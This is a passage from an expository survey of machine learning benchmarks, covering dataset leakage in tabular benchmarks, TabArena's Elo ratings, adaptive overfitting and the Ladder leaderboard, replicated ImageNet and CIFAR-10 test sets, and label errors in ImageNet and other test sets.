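Those explanations are plausible and the experiments behind them were careful, but the ranking depended on the datasets, which other researchers soon examined one by one.

### Leaks and the passage of time

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from the benchmarks then in use, including Grinsztajn's. They found that 11 had leakage, meaning that information about the test answers reaches the model in a way it would not in real use. This can happen when near-duplicate rows are split between the training and test sets. Another 13 had no traceable source or were synthetic with no account of how they were made. A further 25 were not really tabular, such as images flattened into columns, and better methods exist for such data. Of the 44 datasets they counted in Grinsztajn's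 benchmark, seven had leaks and seven were not tabular.

The most common problem was that researchers routinely split datasets at random even when they recorded something that could change over time, as at least 53 of the 100 did. If a table records bicycle rentals hour by hour, a random split puts the hours just before and just after a test hour into the training set, so a model can fill in the gap between them. In real use, it would have to predict next week from the past. The remedy is to train on the earlier rows and test on the later ones, but only 15 datasets came with the dates this requires.

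Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets with dates, four from Kaggle contests and four from a large technology company's systems. These are far larger than the academic datasets, with a median of 261 columns compared with 13 in Grinsztajn's benchmark. To isolate the effect of time, they split each dataset both by date and at random, kept the training and test sets the same sizes, and compared four methods on both kinds of split. On most of the datasets, XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the date-based splits. Part of the advantage of tree-based models on random splits may therefore come from exploiting training rows close in time to the test rows.

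Trees still did well. Among 18 methods, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, ahead of a network that first re-encodes each numerical column, at 3.8. An ensemble that averages the predictions of several such networks came first, at 2.4. The biggest drop was among recent networks that look up similar training rows before they predict, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. They had beaten boosted trees by a good margin on earlier benchmarks, but here their average ranks were 5.6 and 6.0, behind a plain network at 5.0. The researchers hypothesize that old rows may be a poor guide to new ones once conditions have changed, and they also suspect the many noisy columns.

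Three of the four researchers had designed the re-encoding used by the winning network, a possible source of bias, but all four had also worked on one of the look-up methods that did badly. There are only eight datasets, and none comes from medicine or the sciences. Still, for a company that retrains a model every month on last year's customers, they are better evidence than a hundred random splits.

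### TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) went furthest in inspecting datasets for *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier benchmarks. Each had to be unique in the collection, come from a real predictive task and have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. It also needed a suitable licence and rows that could sensibly be split at random, and any leaks had to be reversible. A program can remove duplicates and check sizes, but most of the other criteria required a person to read about each dataset. The team published its notes so that others could object.

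Only 9 of the 72 datasets in OpenML's suite and 12 of the 47 that the team counted in Grinsztajn's benchmark met the criteria. The team also found that different benchmarks used the same name for tables with different columns or different quantities to predict, so comparing scores across benchmarks had often been invalid. PMLB was not among the 13 benchmarks, but its MNIST dataset would fail the criteria because it consists of images, and its parity5 dataset would fail because a fixed rule generates it. Those are good reasons to leave both out of a benchmark meant to represent practical work, but parity5 is still useful for testing what a method can detect.

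None of TabReD's eight datasets passed either, because their data changes over time. TabArena's results therefore hold for problems where future cases resemble past ones, and Rubachev and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect a different ranking where they do not.

TabArena avoids the fault in PMLB's testing procedure by using nested cross-validation, with up to 30 outer splits for the smaller datasets. The team tried 200 random settings for most models, as well as the standard ones, and consulted the developers of many of the models about tuning. They trained about 25 million models in all, using roughly 15 years of computing time.

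The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points for beating another on a dataset, and a gap of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The team fixed an untuned random forest at 1,000 points. These are some of the ratings from version 0.1, released in 2025:

| Model | Kind | Standard settings | Tuned | Tuned, with ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
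| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| TabPFNv2 | Pretrained network | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 |
| Random forest | Trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

Ensembling here means combining versions of one model that have different settings. CatBoost, a tree-based model, ranks first without ensembling, tuned or not, but two neural networks rank above it when ensembling is used. RealMLP gains 220 points from ensembling, while CatBoost gains only 14. Earlier studies that kept only the best setting for each model therefore tested networks well below their best performance, which may explain some of the disagreement between papers.

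First place is uncertain. RealMLP's lead of 37 points over LightGBM means it should win on about 55% of datasets, and each rating has a 95% interval of about 25 points either way. On ordinary processors, RealMLP took nearly two hours per 1,000 rows to train and tune, about 16 times as long as LightGBM's seven minutes. Many users would reasonably choose LightGBM. The random forest, whose family led the comparison of 179 classifiers in 2014, is well behind even after tuning and ensembling, and its rating means it should lose to LightGBM on about 87% of datasets.

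TabPFNv2 is a foundation model for tables, a network pretrained on a large number of other tables. It takes the training rows as part of its input and predicts the test rows without adjusting its weights. Its limits, including a maximum of 10,000 training rows, ruled out 18 of the 51 datasets. For those 18, the team filled in the untuned random forest's results, which lowers TabPFNv2's rating in the table. On the other 33 datasets, TabPFNv2 beat every other model by a large margin.

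Three of the TabArena paper's authors have a stake in the results, since two helped develop TabPFNv2 and the third helped develop RealMLP. Friedman's 2006 advice to distrust a winner whose makers ran the comparison would apply to both models. The authors declare these interests, and the code and individual predictions are public, so rivals can check the results or submit better-tuned versions of their own models. A hidden advantage is therefore harder to keep than it was in 2006, when readers usually had only a printed table.

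Erickson and colleagues also called the contest between trees and networks "a false dichotomy". Their ensemble of all the models beat every individual model, and the highest-rated models did not always contribute the most to it. A method ranked tenth can still improve an ensemble if it makes different mistakes from the top nine. A leaderboard of single models doesn't show this because it scores each model separately.

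### Keeping a benchmark up to date

Usually nobody is responsible for withdrawing a published dataset after researchers find a leak in it. Some of the 11 leaks that Rubachev and colleagues listed were already known, but researchers kept using the datasets. TabArena has maintainers from several institutions, written procedures for adding models and datasets, and version numbers. If someone shows that one of its 51 datasets is faulty, the maintainers can drop it and recompute the ratings from stored predictions without retraining the models.

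Results on a maintained benchmark are harder to compare across years than results on MNIST, where error rates from 1998 and 2012 refer to the same 10,000 digits. An Elo rating also depends on which other models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change when a new one joins, even if the model itself has not changed. Authors who quote a TabArena rating need to give the benchmark version.

SRBench's version numbers can be ambiguous. Its website calls the 2018 comparison version 1.0 and the 2021 one version 2.0, while Imai Aldeia and colleagues use "SRBench 1.0" for the 2021 benchmark and "SRBench 2.0" for their own. Maintaining a benchmark also takes people and money. SRBench's founders described it as a living benchmark in 2021, and its next edition appeared four years later.

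## Whether years of reuse wore out the test sets, 2015 to 2020

Researchers have scored classifiers on the same 10,000 MNIST digits since the 1990s and on the same 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images since 2012. In 1973, Duda and Hart warned against repeatedly refining a classifier based on its results on the same test data. They called this "training on the testing data" and noted that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples. A later textbook, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Few people who work on public benchmarks do so. According to *Datasets*, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

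Adaptive overfitting means tuning methods to one test set by repeated scoring, so that the scores overstate performance on new data. If it had been severe, part of the fall in error on MNIST and ImageNet would not have carried over to new data. From 2015, researchers worked out how bad the problem could get and how a contest could guard against it. In 2019, three groups checked for it using test data that nobody had tuned on.

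### The margin of error for a million models

Picking the best of many models gives a flattering score even if nobody looks at any score until the end. That effect is mild, though. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound with two steps. For one model chosen before anyone looks at the test set, the chance that its measured error is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test examples. For k such models, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

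ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million, because k is inside a logarithm. Even the margin for one model is wider than those given earlier for MNIST, because this bound holds whatever the true error rate is. A test set of this size would be adequate for a million classifiers if researchers could write them all down before testing any.

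### How random guessers can score 56%

The bound no longer applies once researchers use earlier scores to decide what to test next. Blum and Hardt illustrate the effect with an attack. Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an attacker submits 400 lists of random guesses. By luck, each list typically scores about half a percentage point above or below 50%. The attacker then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which puts each of them above 50% by the same amount. The 400 lists now average about 50.4%.

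The attacker then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists. The right answer gets 400 × 0.504, or about 201.6 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it wins on about 56% of the questions. The combined list would still score 50% on new questions. Its score is therefore 6 points too high, which is more than the 2.2 points that the bound allows for 401 models fixed in advance.

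The excess grows roughly with √(k/n), compared with √(ln(k)/n) for fixed models. By this calculation, about 90 random lists produce an excess of 3 points, the same margin that would cover a million fixed models. Hardt and Recht describe the guarantee for adaptive testing as exponentially worse in k.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard that followed Kaggle's rules. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the test data during the contest and keeps the rest for the final ranking. It limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to the fifth decimal place, which is far too fine to hide the small differences that the attack uses. The final list of labels scored clearly better than chance on the 4,000 test labels used for the public leaderboard and about 50% on the 8,000 kept for the final ranking.

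### The Ladder

The attack works because the leaderboard gives a score for every list, including the bad ones. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a submission's error only if it is lower than the best announced error by more than a step size, η, which the organiser chooses. Otherwise it repeats the old best. It rounds each new error it announces to the nearest multiple of η. If η is one percentage point and a participant's best announced error is 20%, the participant sees 20% again after submitting a classifier with an error of 19.5%, and 19% after submitting one with an error of 18.7%.

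With a step of one point, the announced error can fall at most about 100 times, however many submissions a participant makes. This limits the number of possible sequences of feedback, and so the number of classifiers the participant could submit in response. Blum and Hardt count these classifiers and apply the bound for fixed models to all of them at once. They prove that, with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the participant studies all earlier feedback before each submission.

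The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Theorists had already shown, under a standard assumption, that no practical algorithm can score every submission accurately once there are far more submissions than the square of the number of test examples. The guarantee is also loose. For 10,000 test examples and a million submissions, the full formula allows an error of about 19 percentage points, even with the best step size. The guarantee is useful mainly because the error it allows grows so slowly with the number of submissions.

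In experiments, the Ladder did much better than the formula guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, announcing a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Under the random-guessing attack, its error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The top ten stayed almost the same, and the few changes were not statistically significant.

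A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The ImageNet organisers would have needed about 30 times as many test images to keep the same guarantee against a team like Baidu's, which had 30 accounts. Blum and Hardt also suggest running a separate Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of each team, which does not depend on people keeping to one account.

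### New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 to measure how much overfitting had happened (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, takes little compute to train on, so researchers had probably tuned their networks to it even more heavily than to ImageNet.

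For ImageNet, the team imitated the validation set, since most researchers had tuned on it. They searched Flickr as the original team had and kept only photographs uploaded at around the same time. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the pictures much as in the original project, in grids of 48 that also included some original validation images. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency was the share of them who selected it.

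The team then sampled ten new pictures for each class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images in that class. After removing wrong pictures by hand, they had a test set of 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the originals. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original dataset.

They tested dozens of published models on the new pictures. These are some of the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet:

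| Model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Most lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, and losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3 to 15 points. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. That score is between those of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners, so by this measure the drop equalled about five years of progress.

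Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error into three parts. Let L be the error, S the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the endless supplies of images that the two sets were drawn from:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The drop of 11 to 14 points on the new images can be divided into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning on the old images. The distribution gap appears if the new images are of a different kind, for example harder. The third part is chance in the draw of the new images, which with 10,000 of them accounts for at most about one point either way. The drop must therefore come mostly from tuning, from harder images or from both.

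A single model's scores can't separate these two causes, so the team compared models of different ages. Researchers had tuned later models on the validation images for longer and with more earlier results to learn from. If this had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. NASNet's lead over AlexNet was 26.0 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, the results were close to a straight line:

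new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images, the fitted line predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones. The measured accuracy was 67.0%. On CIFAR-10, each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones. On both benchmarks, the models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new images.

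A slope above 1 could arise even if later models handle new data no better than earlier ones. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If all the images get harder by the same amount, a network near 100% loses fewer points than one near 50%, because its skill still far exceeds the difficulty of most images. Converting each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, where 50% is 0 and 84% is about 1, allows for this effect. On this scale, all six models in the table fall by between 0.31 and 0.36, so slightly harder images could explain nearly the whole pattern. The networks newer than AlexNet fall slightly more than AlexNet, but the difference is worth only one or two points of accuracy and could be due to chance.

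The team also built two easier test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, to see how much the selection of images mattered:

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers had selected them | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

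All three sets had passed the same check for wrong labels, yet average accuracy was about 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. That gap is as wide as the range between the weakest and strongest networks published after AlexNet. An accuracy on ImageNet therefore means little unless you know how the images were chosen, although the models ranked in much the same order on all three sets.

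### Why the matched images were harder

Workers had selected the new images slightly more often than the original ones (73% versus 71%), so the new set should not have been harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the way the two sets were matched. The selection frequencies used for matching were noisy because they came from only about ten workers per image.

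They compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the trick coins with the fair coins that also landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The two groups have identical records, but on the next flip about half of the fair coins will land tails. Most pictures in the Flickr pool were poorer examples of their class than the ImageNet pictures, which had already been through a selection, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

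When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. They also found the effect in the earlier study's data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated how the models would have done on new images that truly matched the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modelling the noise that remained with 40 workers reduced it further, to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. This last step depends on assumptions about the shape of the noise, but the reweighting alone removes about half of the drop.

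The correction leaves less room for overfitting, because only about 3.6 points remain to be explained, and part of that may come from other biases, such as some workers being stricter than others. But it also weakens the evidence from the slope, which becomes 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. At the low end of that range, NASNet's 26-point lead over AlexNet would shrink to about 24 points on the new images. The corrected data therefore suggest that progress on the old images carried over almost in full to the new ones, but they no longer suggest that it grew.

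### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allowed a cleaner test. The 50,000 lost test digits that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed came from the same source as the official 10,000, nobody had tuned on them, and no workers had to select them. The two researchers trained a range of classifiers on the usual training set and measured their errors on both groups of test digits:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
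|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Neural network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Group of three convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All the error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits, but the models ranked in almost the same order. In this table, only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 changed places, and they were just four mistakes apart on the official digits. The best settings for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine were the same on both sets of digits. The plain neural network did best with 700 hidden units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but the difference in performance between the two sizes was not significant.

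The recovered digits may simply be a little harder, since they come from many more census workers than the official ones. Nearest neighbours has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's 0.26. In relative terms, however, LeNet-5's error rose by about a third and nearest neighbours' by only 8%, so overfitting may also have contributed. If it did, it added a few tenths of a point to the error after 25 years of use.

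Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, or comparing classifiers on the same test examples, as on the 1999 leaderboard. In their example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes on the 10,000 digits and another makes 170. They share 160 of these mistakes, leaving 40 made only by the first and 10 made only by the second. By the paired formula, a lead of at least 1.7 × √50, or about 12 mistakes, is statistically significant, and the second classifier leads by 30.

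The lead is 30/√50, or 4.24 standard errors, which is far above that threshold. If the classifiers were equally good, a lead that large would arise by chance about 0.0011% of the time. With the Bonferroni correction, the lead would still be significant at the 5% level if the test set had been used for up to 0.05/0.000011, or about 4,545, comparisons.

Estimates of each classifier's absolute error rate become imprecise much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the corrected interval for the first classifier is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%. Researchers can therefore still use a heavily used test set to tell which of two classifiers is better long after it has stopped giving a precise error rate for either. The calculation assumes that researchers planned all the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover an attack like the one with random guessers.

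### Kaggle's second test sets

Kaggle contests can be used to test for overfitting with hardly any distribution gap, because Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random between the public leaderboard and a private set that decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

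In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points and about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Even a contest with 35,247 submissions showed no sign of public scores continuing to rise while private ones stalled. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public scores in one of the four largest contests were about a point too high.

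Five of the 34 contests had larger differences, each with an evident cause. One had not divided its data at random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

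The Kaggle competitions did show some signs of overfitting to the public part of the test sets. Statistically significant differences between public and private scores were more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions and least among each team's first. Many of these differences were tiny and detectable only because the test sets were so large. Kaggle's participants know that the private part decides who wins, which gives them a reason not to tune too closely to the public part. Researchers who report results on a fixed benchmark have no such incentive, so the Kaggle results may be somewhat more reassuring than results on ImageNet would be.

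### Why reuse did so little damage

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave somewhat like the Ladder algorithm. They mostly publish a result only when it clearly beats the previous best, and everyone else builds on the published results without hearing about the failures. This is plausible for a field as a whole, but less so within one laboratory. ImageNet's validation labels are public, so researchers see the scores of all their own failed attempts and can learn from them.

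This protection also weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks where users can weight the criteria as they like, so many different submissions can count as the best. Even if the number of criteria grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, the test data needed in the worst case again grows with √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. In the worst tenth of trials, the leading score was off by at least 8.4 points on average when the attacker saw results by task, and by 4.1 when the attacker saw only one combined score. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

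Having many classes may also have helped, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. Flipping works on a yes-or-no question because the opposite of a wrong answer is right. With 1,000 classes, ruling out one answer still leaves 999 others. A random list of labels for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would get about 50 right, and luck would typically change that by only about seven images. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because 40 of the Kaggle contests used a score normally used for two-class problems, and they also showed little overfitting.

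*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another reason, which is that real models are much alike. Two random guessers disagree on about half of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, so luck typically moves the difference between their scores by about 71 questions, or 0.7 points. Yadav and Bottou's two classifiers differed on only 50 digits, so luck would typically move the difference between their scores by about seven digits, or 0.07 points. Recht and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. They also point out that researchers only test networks that already do well on the training data, a far narrower set than the theory allows for.

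Similarity and pairing best explain the stable rankings, because they apply to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and researchers can check them by counting shared mistakes. They explain less about the absolute scores. On Kaggle, the size of the test sets probably did much to limit score inflation. The contest with the most submissions had about 249,000 public test examples, so even the random-guessing attack with 35,000 lists would have inflated a score by only about 12 points, and ordinary participants were not attempting such an attack.

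### Overfitting that the new test sets could have missed

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not reveal whether reuse had raised every model's score by the same amount. A uniform rise of two points, for example, would leave the slope and the order of the models unchanged. To rule this out, they would have needed a second test set from the same source, kept hidden from the start, and they knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

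A recent experiment suggests that tuning on a test set tends to cause such a constant shift. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and a simplified relative of MNIST. For each of eight networks per benchmark, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and chose the best, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data.

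Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on one of the small language tasks. When all eight networks had this advantage, their ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. But when only one network had it, that network moved up at least one place in 18 of 40 cases. A similar unfairness probably affected the comparison of 179 classifiers.

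Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings and did not use earlier scores to choose later settings, so their experiment is weak evidence about the effects of years of deliberate refinement. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which reviews the earlier studies, likewise concludes that reuse can still create a gap of varying size between test scores and true performance. Small leads, such as a few digits on MNIST or a tenth of a point on ImageNet, are the most likely to be affected.

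Small test sets are at greater risk. The studies that found little harm from reuse mostly concern test sets of 10,000 examples or more, while most UCI and PMLB datasets are far smaller. With 200 test rows and two classes, the random-guessing attack needs only 50 scores to inflate the result by about 16 points. Ordinary researchers inflate their results far less, but those who tune methods on the same few hundred rows for years have no separate test data, such as the recovered MNIST digits or a private leaderboard, to check their results against.

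## What ImageNet's labels measure, 2018 to 2026

The replicated test set showed that progress on ImageNet mostly carried over to new photographs. But its makers had copied the original labelling method, so the new labels would share any faults caused by that method. Other researchers looked for such faults by relabelling the validation images.

### How a yes-or-no check produces wrong labels

ImageNet's workers voted on one class at a time, without knowing what the other classes were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query therefore supplied the label, and the workers could only accept or reject it.

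Many photographs show objects from several classes, such as a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, but are labeled only with the class used in the search that found them. Some classes also overlap. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a "tusker" is any animal with visible tusks, so most pictures of African elephants fit two classes. Other classes, such as ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier, take expertise to tell apart, and a worker without it will probably accept any plausible breed.

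Tsipras and colleagues tested this on 10,000 validation images by asking new workers the original yes-or-no question about several candidate labels for each image. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. When workers instead saw the likely labels side by side and had to pick one per object, they chose far fewer labels. The workers found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labeled.

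Duplicate images show how arbitrary a label can be. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, each with a different label from the validation image. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. Experts had relabelled the validation images matching 331 of the training copies, and about two-thirds of those copies had labels that were also valid.

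### Reassessed labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. They collected candidate labels from six varied models. They kept ImageNet's label where all the models agreed with it, and had five workers judge each candidate label for the remaining 24,889 images. A statistical model then combined the answers, giving less weight to workers who often seemed to be wrong. The result, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they got no label.

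A model's answer counts as right under ReaL if it matches any of an image's labels:

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| NASNet | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| ImageNet's own labels | 100% | 90.02% |

By this measure, the two best models were already slightly more accurate than the original labels used to score them. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by 0.01 points, or about five images, on ReaL. A one-point gain on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

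ReaL also has errors, which probably explains some of that flattening. But Beyer and colleagues also found that models had learned which of several valid labels was likely to be the ImageNet label. More than three-quarters of the "desktop computer" pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid classes at random would match ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time.

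Tsipras and colleagues found that models matched ImageNet's label much more often than a random choice among the objects would, even on images where most people chose a different main object. This is evidence against the explanation that models match the labels legitimately, by naming the most prominent object, which is usually the one ImageNet labels. Their example is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People tend to name the military uniform in these pictures, but a model can learn that ImageNet images containing a uniform often have the label "pickelhaube".

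### Trained people and the remaining mistakes

Ordinary workers can't identify a terrier's breed from a picture, so Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues labeled the images themselves for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Three of them spent three months judging every distinct answer that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images, about half of which came from the replicated test set. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. They found more than one valid class in 18.2% of the validation images. The networks' accuracy on the new labels was typically 8.9 percentage points higher than their top-1 accuracy, but they ranked in nearly the same order.

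Five of the researchers then trained on other images and took the test. On 1,000 validation images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. Three of the five had seen the test images during the relabelling, but the top scorer had not. On the 590 object classes, the best person was right more than 99% of the time and the best network 95%. The replicated test set was harder for the networks, which lost five to eight points, than for the trained people, who lost less than one.

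By 2022 the networks had caught up with people. Vasudevan and colleagues had five reviewers examine each of the 676 apparent mistakes that one network had made on Shankar and colleagues' validation labels. The reviewers decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the network's answer was right or debatable or the label was faulty. After the same review, a second network, Greedy Soups, had an accuracy of 98.6%. It also scored 98.6% on the 1,000 images that people had labelled, compared with 97.4% for the best person. That is 14 mistakes against 26, a difference that is statistically borderline if they made no mistakes on the same images and clearer if they made some. On objects alone, the best person was still slightly ahead, at 99.0% to 98.8%.

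The procedure somewhat favoured the networks, because reviewing only a network's apparent mistakes can raise its score but never lower it. Nobody checks the images where the network and the label are wrong in the same way. But the reviewers judged that about 40% of the first network's 378 remaining mistakes would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

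### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels more widely. Their program compared each label with a trained model's predicted probabilities and flagged the suspicious ones. Five workers then saw each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. These are some of the estimates:

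| Test data | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (validation) | Photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

Most of these figures are too low because the program misses errors. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet images that it had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests that nearly 20% of all ImageNet labels have problems. That total includes images that fit two classes, so the share of labels that are simply false is lower.

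Even MNIST's 0.15% matters at the top of its leaderboard. It amounts to 15 of the 10,000 test digits, and for ten of those, most workers agreed on a different digit from the label. If the workers were right, a system that read every digit correctly would be marked wrong ten times. In that case, the best published system, which is marked wrong nine times, must match at least one wrong label.

Removing the faulty ImageNet labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks. But on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a different label, replacing the original labels with the corrected ones nearly reversed the order. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic errors in the labels. They also calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such images made up 9% of the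 test set instead of 2.9%.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. A network can't match both labels of an image, so the networks that match the wrong labels most often have fewer chances to match the right ones. The researchers also used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag the images and propose the alternative labels. Networks that make the same predictions as ResNet-50 therefore have an advantage on this set, which may be why ResNet-50 came second.

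### Relabelling in 2026

A group at the Czech Technical University in Prague has since relabelled the validation set with less dependence on any one model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) covers 625 classes, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,000. Seven trained annotators worked through related classes together, revised unclear definitions and drew a box around each object they noticed. They found that 33.3% of the images fit more than one class and that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

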